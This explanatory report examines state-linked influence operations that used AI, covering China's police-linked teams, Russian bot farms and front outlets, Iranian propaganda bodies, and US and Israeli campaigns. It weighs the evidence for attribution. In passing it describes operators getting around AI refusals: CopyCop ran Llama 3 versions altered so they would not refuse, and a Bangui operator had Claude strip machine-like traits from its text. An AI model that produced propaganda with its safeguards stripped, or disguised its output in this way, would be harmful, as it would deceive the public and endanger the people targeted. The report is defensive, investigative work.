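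The biggest loss at X is the sets of posts from state-linked accounts that Twitter regularly released before Musk's takeover. Researchers could use them to test the company's conclusions. Meta gives researchers access to an archive of content from networks it has removed. The AI companies have not released comparable collections of prompts. They have some reason for caution, because prompts can contain other people's personal data and publishing every clue would help operators avoid detection.

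The United States government has cut back even more sharply:

- *The FBI.* Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- *The State Department.* Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority lapse in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor office the following April, accusing it of censoring Americans.
- *The intelligence agencies.* Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere in her office.

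These units could draw on intercepted communications and human sources, which companies do not have. Brandt, who once directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to report as routinely as social media companies learned to do. Such reports would help other investigators find leads, but they would not replace intelligence about who gives the orders.

### What is missing from the record

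The companies publish only a selection of cases. Anthropic describes its published cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found and warns that they are not typical misuse. None of the reports gives a total to compare the cases against, such as the number of operations that used a model or the number of suspicious accounts that staff examined. The companies also don't publish a false positive rate for these investigations, so outsiders don't know how often they ban genuine users by mistake.

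Researchers could in principle estimate how many operations exist from the overlap between investigators' findings. Suppose OpenAI finds *a* operations, Meta finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists. Meta has then found *c/a* of the operations on OpenAI's list. If it found the same share of all operations, the total is about *a × b / c*. With 20 operations on OpenAI's list, 30 on Meta's and 6 on both, the estimate is 100, including 56 that neither company has found.

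This works only if the companies find operations independently, but they often share tips, as in the Burke case. If OpenAI told Meta about six more operations, Meta's list would grow to 36 and the overlap to 12. The estimate would then fall to 60, although the real total had not changed. Easily spotted operations would also tend to appear on both lists, lowering the estimate further. A useful estimate would require companies to record who found each operation first and how. In the August 2026 report, Meta described how it found the operations in four of its nine main case studies, and OpenAI's tip was the only specific lead it named.

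Reports also rarely say how long an operation ran before anyone noticed. Somebody registered the Burke Institute's website in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI exposed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez found no articles in archived copies from before October 2025, which suggests about ten months of visible activity. OpenAI has not said when the operators first used ChatGPT or when its staff first suspected them, though it was examining the website by 17 July 2026, more than five weeks before publication. Most of the French advertising agency's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December on, so those accounts were probably at least four months old when Anthropic disrupted the operation.

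Cases become harder for outsiders to check once they are public. After OpenAI published its findings, Kate Howell's name on the Burke Institute's website changed to Kate Hooper's, so later visitors would have seen the name of one of the true authors. Retellings also introduce errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez described all 34 copied articles as misattributed, but OpenAI had said only some were. Attribution can also take years. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* linked an operation called "Endless Mayfly" to Iran's International Union of Virtual Media about six years after the Canadian research group Citizen Lab exposed the operation.

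### Why the same countries keep appearing

Russia, Iran and China dominate the published cases. In 2024, according to Social Media Today, Meta's running total was 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China. By August 2026 the figures were 53, 41 and 14. Among these three countries, Russia's share rose only from 48 to 49 per cent, and Iran's stayed at 38. The balance may be stable, or Meta may keep finding the kinds of networks it already knows how to look for.

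Access rules probably add to the tilt in AI companies' reports towards operations from China and Russia. OpenAI does not allow users in either country, so an operator there breaks its rules just by using the service, and the VPN used to reach it can attract attention. A contractor in Washington or London can open an ordinary account. In the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), four of the ten cases probably came from China. OpenAI also presents its work as a defence against "authoritarian regimes", which may influence where its investigators look first.

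The companies sometimes expose operations that serve other interests. Meta's nine main case studies in August 2026 included an Israeli influence-for-hire network and a pro-Ukrainian network, which Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. None of the nine operations came from the United States or China. This is weak evidence about American operations, because there may have been few of them or nobody may have found them.

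Counting operations by country of origin can also hide who commissioned them. Meta listed one network under France and Spain, although it thought the freelancers behind it were probably working for Russians. If a government hires people abroad to run an operation, it may therefore be counted under another country.

### When the investigator is also the target

OpenAI had a direct stake in the subject of its June 2026 report on China. In the case it named "Data Center Bandwagon", personas posing as Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Those in the "Tech and Tariffs" case attacked American trade and technology policy, and OpenAI connected them to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI needs new data centres, and the report called them a foundation of American technological leadership. The company would benefit if the public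 came to associate complaints about data centres with Beijing.

This interest could have affected which findings OpenAI put first. The same users also harassed Chinese dissidents and spread antisemitic tropes, but the report's title is about AI debates. Some journalists were unimpressed. PC Gamer wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

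OpenAI had said much the same. It rated the activity Category One, the lowest level, and described people's worries about energy prices as existing and legitimate. It also admitted that it could not establish who employed the "Tech and Tariffs" users, and that ChatGPT had given them general advice on data storage for a system to monitor online opinion. These details are one reason to trust OpenAI's account, because a company that wanted only to raise the alarm would have had little reason to include them.

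The evidence that the data-centre personas were fake is also strong. Their operators wrote in Chinese while posing as Americans, asked for code to automate logins, and uploaded a work report on how to build believable Facebook accounts and avoid detection. Organisations other than OpenAI had also reported similar campaigns earlier. In 2022 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant described fake pro-Chinese accounts attacking Western rare-earth companies that competed with China's.

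The claim that the same network targeted OpenAI itself is less certain; OpenAI called the connection likely. ChatGPT had not written the posts about stolen data, so OpenAI had no prompts to match them with. It relied instead on behaviour on X. The accounts behind those posts reposted and amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within hours. Independently of OpenAI's assessment, X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post. This supports the view that they were fake but does not show who ran them.

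OpenAI did not say how many posts about data centres the operators published, so readers cannot compare the campaign's size with that of the much larger American debate on the subject. The report also gives readers no basis for dismissing a genuine critic of data centres as a Chinese persona.

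## What have China, Russia and Iran done?

China, Russia and Iran have all used false identities abroad with some help from AI, but the evidence for each country comes from different kinds of sources. The fullest account of China's work is a set of progress reports that a user linked to the police asked ChatGPT to edit. American court papers and sanctions notices name some of the people and organisations behind Russian operations. Much of the evidence about Iran comes from operators who told an AI model where they worked. These sources differ in how firmly they link each operation to a government, and in how many of the operators' claims outsiders can check.

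### China's "cyber special operations"

In February 2026, OpenAI described status reports on what their author called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. According to one draft, 300 operators in the author's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms. OpenAI inferred from mentions of similar teams in other provinces that the operations employed at least several hundred people across China.

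These operators reportedly had thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks such as Weibo and on more than 300 foreign platforms. They claimed to have posted millions of times on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands of times on the foreign ones. If those figures are right, only about one post in a hundred appeared on a foreign platform.

The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, and several depended on impersonation. Operators said they had opened accounts in the names of leading dissidents on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The aim was to make any dissident who joined later compete with copies. They also said they had created dozens of accounts imitating Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. Operators reportedly once posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that their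 public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI searched for public traces of these claims, with mixed results:

| Claim in the reports | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A hashtag calling the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | The same hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in May 2024 |
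| False news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone | A 2023 Voice of America report on such posts, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five copies of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches for two other critics |
| Invented stories tying three dissidents to one sex scandal | Posts on several platforms that always named the same three people |
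| Thousands of false complaints to X about Hui Bo's replies | A restriction on his account, but no evidence of what caused it |
| Over 50 fake accounts harassing a pro-Taiwan user, who also received terrorist images privately | No match |
| Operators posing as American immigration officials | No match |
| Forged documents from a US county court, meant to get a dissident's account removed | No match; a Chinese official said the attempt was never completed |
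| 300 operators in one province | No independent confirmation |

The hashtag is the best match. It belonged to a campaign against Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, that ChatGPT had refused to help plan. So few people had seen the hashtag that anyone who could name it probably had inside knowledge. The website's name is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already published a report about the site.

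One X account was also active in both the campaign against Takaichi and the harassment of dissidents. In November 2025 it posted the hashtag five times. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January insulting the dissident Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

The claims without matches could still be true, because a private warning from a fake official leaves no public trace and platforms may have removed other evidence. Without matches, though, the most serious allegations, including those about pressure on dissidents' families, depend almost entirely on the operators' own statements.

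AI's role is less clear than the scale of the work. OpenAI did not think its models had produced the posts it found online. According to the reports, teams ran open-weight models on their own computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. One monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

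The dates suggest that the teams added AI to methods they already had. The false news of Jie's death spread in August 2023, more than a year before either language model came out. The five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui Bo were created the month before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. An operator can copy a real person's name and photograph without AI, so these accounts may not be AI personas.

The evidence shows that the operations are at least linked to the state. If the reports are genuine, they come close to showing that the state directed the operations, because they describe public security teams reporting on their own work. Earlier findings are consistent with this. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign of fake accounts and harassment against dissidents, and Meta tied Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.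 China's foreign ministry rejected the US charges as political manipulation.

### What did GoLaxy sell, and what did it use?

GoLaxy is a Beijing technology company that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents. Two of the researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described them in a *New York Times* essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025).

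The documents advertised the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. It was supposed to collect large numbers of social media posts, build a profile of each target's views and habits, and use DeepSeek's model to write messages suited to that person. Lifelike accounts would deliver the messages and adjust to the replies. The system would combine profiling, writing and conversation, which many of the operations described so far handled separately.

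The evidence that GoLaxy collected data is stronger than the evidence that it ran personas. According to the Vanderbilt researchers, the company had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Much of the information in such files can come from public sources, and having a file on someone does not show that anyone sent them a message.

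The researchers also said that GoLaxy had used its technology in Hong Kong around the 2020 national security law and in Taiwan before the 2024 election. They did not report a campaign aimed at Americans. Neither their essay nor Julian Barnes's accompanying news article, *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), identified fake accounts that a platform had traced to the company, so outsiders cannot tell how many personas there were in Hong Kong or Taiwan, or whether they worked as advertised.

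GoLaxy denied the account, telling the *Times* that it had not built a bot network or done any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and that its products relied mainly on open-source data. The company's origins justify calling it state-linked, but they don't show that the state directed any particular campaign.

### Meliorator, a Russian bot farm

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of accounts built with software called Meliorator. According to its court filings, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, began organising the software's development in early 2022 because RT's leaders wanted ways to spread material beyond television. A year later, the filings say, an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members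 included RT staff, and the department said it used the accounts to spread disinformation for the Russian government.

American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described the software, Meliorator, in a joint advisory published the same day. Its false identities were called "souls" and the actions they could take were called "thoughts". An operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in details such as a location, political views and a biography. It could then make groups of accounts post, like and repost together. One persona posing as an American replied to a congressional candidate's posts about Ukraine with a video of Vladimir Putin justifying the war.

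The operators supplied the accounts' email addresses through two internet domains they controlled. The Justice Department seized both domains and obtained warrants to search 968 accounts on X, which suspended them. The advisory listed seven countries where the network had spread disinformation, including the United States, Germany, Ukraine and Israel. RT responded to reporters with a joke about Russians loving farming instead of addressing the accusation.

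Meliorator is now mainly of historical interest. It automated creating profiles more than conversation, and it worked only on X, although the agencies expected its developers to extend it. It remains exceptional as evidence because the court papers connect a specific persona tool to a broadcaster, a security service and Kremlin money.

### Manuel Godsin's articles

Much less is known about a typical case, such as the operation behind Dr Manuel Godsin, the invented scholar with the Bergen doctorate. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from Meta and banned one ChatGPT account. The newsletter Africa Confidential had already reported that Godsin did not exist.

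OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" after an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. Most of the output praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, often by using a local grievance. Three articles accused the German arms maker Rheinmetall of using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls. Other prompts concerned court cases about British soldiers in Kenya, and one Godsin article accused a British charity, Crisis Action, of stirring up protests in South Africa.

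The user used ChatGPT to generate the long articles and the posts for Facebook pages that imitated news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The user also experimented with Google's Gemini for images. Naming Godsin as the author let editors present the articles as an expert's work, and South Africa's *Sunday Independent* published one with his biography.

It is unknown who employed the user's manager, and Facebook's page information listed administrators in Ukraine as well as Russia. On this evidence, the operation was probably run from Russia and state-aligned.

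### Wagner's successors in Bangui and Latin America

Two other Russian cases lead back to the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency and founded the Wagner mercenary group. He died in 2023, but parts of his influence business survived under the names Politology and La Compañía ("the Company").

In one case, Anthropic banned the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The operator produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, had found that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator gave Claude a topic and a pro-Russian or anti-French line to include, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and graphics. The operator also told Claude to remove habits that would make the text look machine-written.

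Anthropic's account mentions no invented reporter comparable to Godsin. Here a real station with local employees provided the disguise, and most of the text read like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. That makes it a marginal example of an AI persona, although the concealment was thorough:

- Staff contracts drafted with Claude required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent".
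- The operator made false documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, using original design files.
- The operators gave up airtime in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training scheme for foreign journalists, as part of a plan to get their stories onto the national broadcaster.

Besides trying to persuade people, the operator kept updated files on opposition politicians and asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

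Anthropic thought this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, which Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, is believed to have taken over in late 2023. This connection to the SVR strongly supports calling the operation state-linked, but Anthropic called it "state-directed" without publishing any order from the SVR. The group behind All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation and then confirmed the identities of those involved, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

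A Central African opposition alliance called for an official inquiry into the Russian operation, according to the Portuguese news report *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (Executive Digest, 2026).

The other case, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that its front organisation, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and India's relations with countries there. The operators may have chosen this subject because it has no obvious connection with Russia or Ukraine.

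The operators apparently controlled the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Most personas are used to persuade the public, but Clark was probably most useful for dealing with the centre's unwitting local staff. Unlike invented journalists, these employees could produce original work, attend meetings and answer questions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling it the most complex front identity the company had disrupted.

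Much of the operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of it tried to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) also lists Ecuador and Peru among the targets. The operators sometimes used ChatGPT to prepare fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In most cases, though, OpenAI saw no campaign material in the prompts, and the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior.

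OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any organisation, but said the evidence suggested connections to Politology. Argentina's government had announced in June 2025 that its intelligence service had uncovered a group of Russian residents working for La Compañía, and the Russian embassy in Buenos Aires rejected the accusation. If Dark Clark was connected to Politology, it was linked to the Russian state through the SVR. The published evidence for this link is weaker than in the Bangui case, where investigators identified the people involved.

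### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that researchers also associate with the label Storm-1516. The security company Recorded Future says its operator is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. Its early sites relied on invented reporters. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University examined one of these sites, DC Weekly, in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023). They found that the photograph of a supposed journalist, Jessica Devlin, showed a real New York writer, Judy Batalion.

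At first the network used a commercial AI model to rewrite articles from real outlets. It sometimes published its instructions to the model by mistake, which helped investigators. Recorded Future found a French article that still contained a request to take a conservative line against President Emmanuel Macron's policies.

CopyCop then moved to models it ran itself. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future identified these as versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, altered so that they would not refuse requests. It counted at least 200 new sites since March 2025, aimed mainly at the United States, France and Canada. Another 94 sites aimed at Germany brought the year's total to nearly 300. The sites posed as local newspapers, political movements and fact-checking organisations.

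The evidence of state involvement is stronger here than for most networks of websites. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with Dougan, and on its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, directed the centre and paid for its AI server, at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the flat that housed the server. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government.

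CopyCop runs its own models, so researchers have to rely on its websites. They can count the articles and domains but rarely see managers' instructions.

### Three Iranian institutions

Anthropic removed three accounts that belonged to people working in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. The operators described their work as "soft war" or "cognitive warfare" and cited *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty. All three used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals, sets of personas and lists of targets.

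Iran's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, sends cultural attachés abroad. Its user prepared a nine-part programme of foreign influence and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral, in documents carrying the organisation's branding. The user wrote that attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director". In practice, this meant having people who seemed independent of the state deliver its message.

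The second institution, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, ran a "command room" in a seminary in Mashhad. Its content factory, Manjanegh ("Catapult"), used dozens of activists to rewrite public reports by Iran's security services. They published the results under personas with no visible link to those services, and paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

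Anthropic traced the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to the Islamic Propaganda Organization. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND. The official also wrote messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel military. Anthropic lists this as impersonation, but it could also have been ghostwriting, since the observatory and the IRGC belong to the same state. The published evidence is not enough to tell which.

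Across the three operations, the operators used Claude in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to reach 20 languages. They wanted it to look as if foreign writers had written the posts and ordinary citizens had started the hashtags. Some of the material attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that Iran persecutes. Anthropic found content circulating on Iranian messaging services and on accounts sympathetic to the IRGC, but it did not say how many personas were in use, so the plans are much better documented than the results.

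The operators' ties to these institutions make the operations state-linked and, at least in the Bina official's case, probably state-directed. The evidence does not show whether a higher authority coordinated the three institutions. All three cited the same doctrine, but Iranian officials could have taken it from public speeches.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

An operation that OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used them to offer articles about Iran, the United States and the Middle East to online publications. The operation's ChatGPT users worked mainly in Persian, connected through VPNs, and were probably in Iran.

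Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the seven, called himself an American freelance writer. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), a small Florida newspaper ran his column warning about the consequences of war with Iran. Articles under his name also appeared in Middle East Monitor and on Daily Kos, an American political site where members can publish their own posts without an editor's approval.

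His social media accounts linked him to Iran. The Straits Times reports that X showed a connection through a "West Asia android app", while Instagram placed the account in Iran. Location labels can be wrong, but the Persian prompts also pointed to Iran.

According to Antoniuk, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. They also produced batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found almost 100 articles at about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, and the pace increased after the war began. Including reprints, that averages about one article a month for each journalist, which a human freelancer could easily write. AI seems to have helped mainly by improving the operators' English and making their messages to editors more convincing.

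The operators' internal reports suggest that they worked for an organisation, but OpenAI did not say who employed them. "Bogus Bylines" should therefore count as an Iranian-run, state-aligned operation, one level below the three institutions.

### How do the three countries organise the work?

The published cases suggest different employers and different kinds of cover:

| | China | Russia | Iran |
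|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Police-linked teams in the provinces, and private technology firms | Contractors, Prigozhin's former network, state media and intelligence services | State cultural and religious bodies, and unidentified teams |
| Typical disguise | Copies of dissidents, and ordinary foreigners | Local news outlets, scholars and research centres | Western journalists, foreign writers and ordinary citizens |
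| Real people who help | Influencers, whom operators ask for support | Local journalists and researchers, some unaware of the Russian role | Activists who rewrite official material |
| Known use of AI | Reports; local models for monitoring and writing, by the operators' account | Articles, false documents, staff management and reports | Plans, personas, articles and pitches to editors |

China's police-linked teams seem to focus mostly on particular critics. They copy a dissident's name, damage their reputation and try to get their account closed. This can succeed without persuading the wider public, because the dissident is the intended audience. Private companies have run other campaigns, such as the one about American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators of that campaign posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer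 to keep criticising the United States.

Russian operations involve more intermediaries. RT staff developed Meliorator, an FSB officer took charge of its use, and the GRU reportedly financed CopyCop through a Moscow think tank. Commercial firms also take part. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a group that had returned after an earlier ban and whose work resembled a marketing company's. Using many intermediaries lets Russia continue when it loses one, as it did after Prigozhin's death, and makes it hard to prove who gave an order.

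Iran's identified operators work more like ordinary civil servants, writing plans for ministries, using official branding and justifying their work with published doctrine. Other Iranian operations look more like conventional comment farms. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes operators, probably Iranian, who asked ChatGPT in Persian for short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted the comments on X.

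These contrasts come from a small number of exposed cases and could change with the next leak. A similarity across all three countries is harder to dismiss. Operators in each used commercial AI models to write for their superiors as well as for the public.

This may be partly because AI companies can see only how their own models are used. If a Chinese team writes its posts with a model on its own computers and sends only the monthly report to ChatGPT, OpenAI will see an operation that uses AI for paperwork. The companies' reports are therefore better evidence of how these operations are managed than of how much of their public content AI produces. In a passage that Antoniuk quotes, OpenAI said the two operations it exposed in October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

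## What have the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates done abroad?

Investigators have also linked false online identities to the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The American evidence consists of lists of technology the military wanted to buy, and accounts and websites that researchers traced to the military. Most of the Israeli cases involve a private firm or an unknown client, with no direct link to any government. The UAE case comes from one user's work with Claude.

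### What did US Special Operations Command ask for?

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which leads the country's elite military units, has coordinated influence operations abroad for years. It also draws up lists of technologies it would like companies to develop. The Intercept has covered three such lists. *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023) describes one that SOCOM updated in October 2022. *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) describes a 76-page list from the Joint Special Operations Command, which is part of SOCOM. *Pentagon Document* covers a SOCOM list from 2025.

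| Reported in | What the military wanted | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Deepfake videos, and a way to take over household devices to learn which messages local people might accept | Influence operations, "digital deception" and "disinformation campaigns" |
| 2024 | Invented people with photographs of identity-card quality, several facial expressions and "selfie video" | To "gather information from public online forums" |
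| 2025 | AI agents with specialised roles, automated replies, and simulations of whole societies for testing messages | To "increase the scale of influence operations" |

The 2024 list comes closest to describing an AI persona. Each profile was to show someone who is "recognizable as human but does not exist in the real world", in a selfie video with a matching fake background that platforms' algorithms could not detect. The stated purpose was to collect information, not to persuade people. The Intercept suggests one reason that a profile used only to read forums might need such a video: many services now ask new users for one to prove that they are real.

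The 2025 list centres on persuasion. SOCOM wanted software that would collect posts, analyse them and reply in ways that "suppress dissenting arguments". It would also look up people who tried to discredit the military's messages and use what it found to write something aimed at them personally. GoLaxy, the Beijing company, advertised something similar in its internal documents. SOCOM said it needed the software because online debate moves too fast for its staff to keep up.

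SOCOM did not answer The Intercept's questions in 2023. Two years later its spokesperson, Dan Lessard, confirmed that it was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that Pentagon rules required human oversight and decision-making, and that the operations "do not target the American public". The oversight requirement is hard to reconcile with the request. If the military buys a system because people reply too slowly, people probably can't approve every reply either, so oversight would mostly mean setting limits beforehand and checking samples afterwards.

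All three lists are evidence of what the military planned. SOCOM expected to buy the items on the 2025 list over the following five to seven years. The Intercept's articles name no supplier for the personas or the agents and describe no operation that used them.

### From fake accounts to paid advertisements

The American operations that researchers have documented used much simpler technology. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that studies online networks, published "Unheard Voice", an analysis of well over 100 Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. DiResta, who co-wrote the report, looks back on the investigation in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026). The operators had used AI-generated profile photographs, front media outlets and coordinated posts, mainly to reach audiences in the Middle East and Central Asia. Some of the accounts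 spread a rumour that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran without their organs.

These personas were only partly the work of AI. Software made their faces, but people presumably wrote most of their posts, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. Almost nobody engaged with the personas, and some were poorly disguised, linking to websites whose footers named US Central Command as their sponsor.

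A month after the report came out, the *Washington Post* revealed that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its secret psychological operations. According to DiResta, officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when they spread true information.

A 2024 Reuters investigation found that fake accounts created by the Pentagon had called China's Sinovac vaccine "fake" during the pandemic, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. Reuters reported that General Jonathan Braga, then in charge of special operations in the Pacific, had pressed Washington to back the campaign, which is evidence that the state directed it.

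In April 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept identified two of the Pentagon's newer websites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, both launched in 2023. DiResta then found five more with the same type of internal version number. They publish for Latin Americans, Russian speakers and readers in the Indo-Pacific, among others.

Four of the seven sites share a tracking tag with an older site that named the US military's Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the Pentagon's first foreign-language news sites from 2008, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta cautions that these links do not prove who commissions or edits the articles. The two sites that Biddle identified say that the US government funds them, so the main uncertainty about them is which part of the government is responsible.

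The sites seem to have used paid promotion to reach their audience. Posts from their main X accounts drew more than 67 million views. Of those, 56 million went to 227 mostly Spanish-language posts by one outlet, Entorno Diario, an average of about 247,000 views a post. Its English-language account published similar material and averaged 18 views a post. X has no full public archive of advertisements, so DiResta inferred the promotion there from these patterns, but Google's and Meta's archives both showed advertisements for the network.

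DiResta found no sign that fake personas were promoting the articles. Invented people may still have a place in the network, in two ways:

- *The newsreader.* At least one site used an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram. The sites' social media profiles did not mention American funding, so a viewer who never opened the website would not have learned who was behind the broadcast. That makes the newsreader a borderline case of an undisclosed AI persona.
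- *The writers.* DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 names that appeared on articles. One was a Chinese transliteration of Garfield, the cartoon cat, and another matched a fictional journalist in the film *Passengers*. Some of the 31 may be real people with no online presence, or local writers who need a pseudonym for safety.

The articles were mostly accurate. In a sample of 42 from Entorno Diario, DiResta found one major factual error, which confused two drug cartels. The slant came from what the editors chose to cover. About 70 per cent of the 553 articles that DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to present China's role in Latin America favourably. Some readers sensed that something was wrong and asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check individual claims. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok never mentioned that the US government was paying for the outlet.

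### STOIC and its reported client

In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI named one Israeli company, STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. STOIC's accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and commented on the war in Gaza. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts from the same network. Neither OpenAI nor Meta named a client.

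A week later, the *New York Times* reported, citing officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The fake accounts had urged American lawmakers, particularly Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military. The ministry denied any involvement.

If the newspaper's account is right, STOIC's campaign was state-directed. The two technology companies had identified the firm from its accounts and prompts, but only people with knowledge of the contract could identify the customer.

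### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers, most of them at Citizen Lab in Toronto, called it PRISONBREAK. The network was created in 2023 but did almost nothing until January 2025. Citizen Lab found that its activity after that at least partly matched the timing of Israel's military campaign against Iran in June 2025.

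The accounts routinely posted AI-generated images and video, and according to CyberScoop they also imitated real news outlets. This does not prove that the personas themselves were created with AI, so some of the profiles may have been ordinary fake accounts.

Fittarelli and colleagues consider the operation "most likely" the work of an Israeli government entity or of a private subcontractor working closely with one. In either case, it would be at least state-linked. Their wording leaves open which part of the government was involved and whether officials ran the accounts themselves.

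The match with the military campaign is useful evidence, but its strength depends on whether someone prepared the posts before the air strikes. That would point to inside knowledge, whereas anyone who follows the news can post about a strike soon afterwards.

The accounts called for an uprising but did not cause one. In Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, Alberto Fittarelli described the supposed grassroots movement as "completely synthetic" and said it had never gained any traction in real life.

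### "Sophie" and the French municipal elections

In 2026, investigators traced two campaigns in Europe to Israel. One targeted La France Insoumise, a left-wing party, before France's municipal elections in March. Viginum, the French government agency that detects foreign interference online, named the operation "Rokh Solis" and published its evidence in June.

One of the operation's websites presented itself as the blog of "Sophie", who claimed to be a former colleague of the party's candidate for mayor of Marseille and accused him of rape. Viginum classed the operation's stories as manifestly inaccurate or misleading. A video showed a woman from behind, speaking in an altered voice. The site said that Sophie was a pseudonym, which plausibly explained why she had no traceable past.

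The site also carried images made with Gemini, Google's AI model, and other material on Sophie's Facebook page was probably AI-generated. Viginum does not say that AI wrote the testimony or generated the woman in the video, so AI may have played only a small part in this persona.

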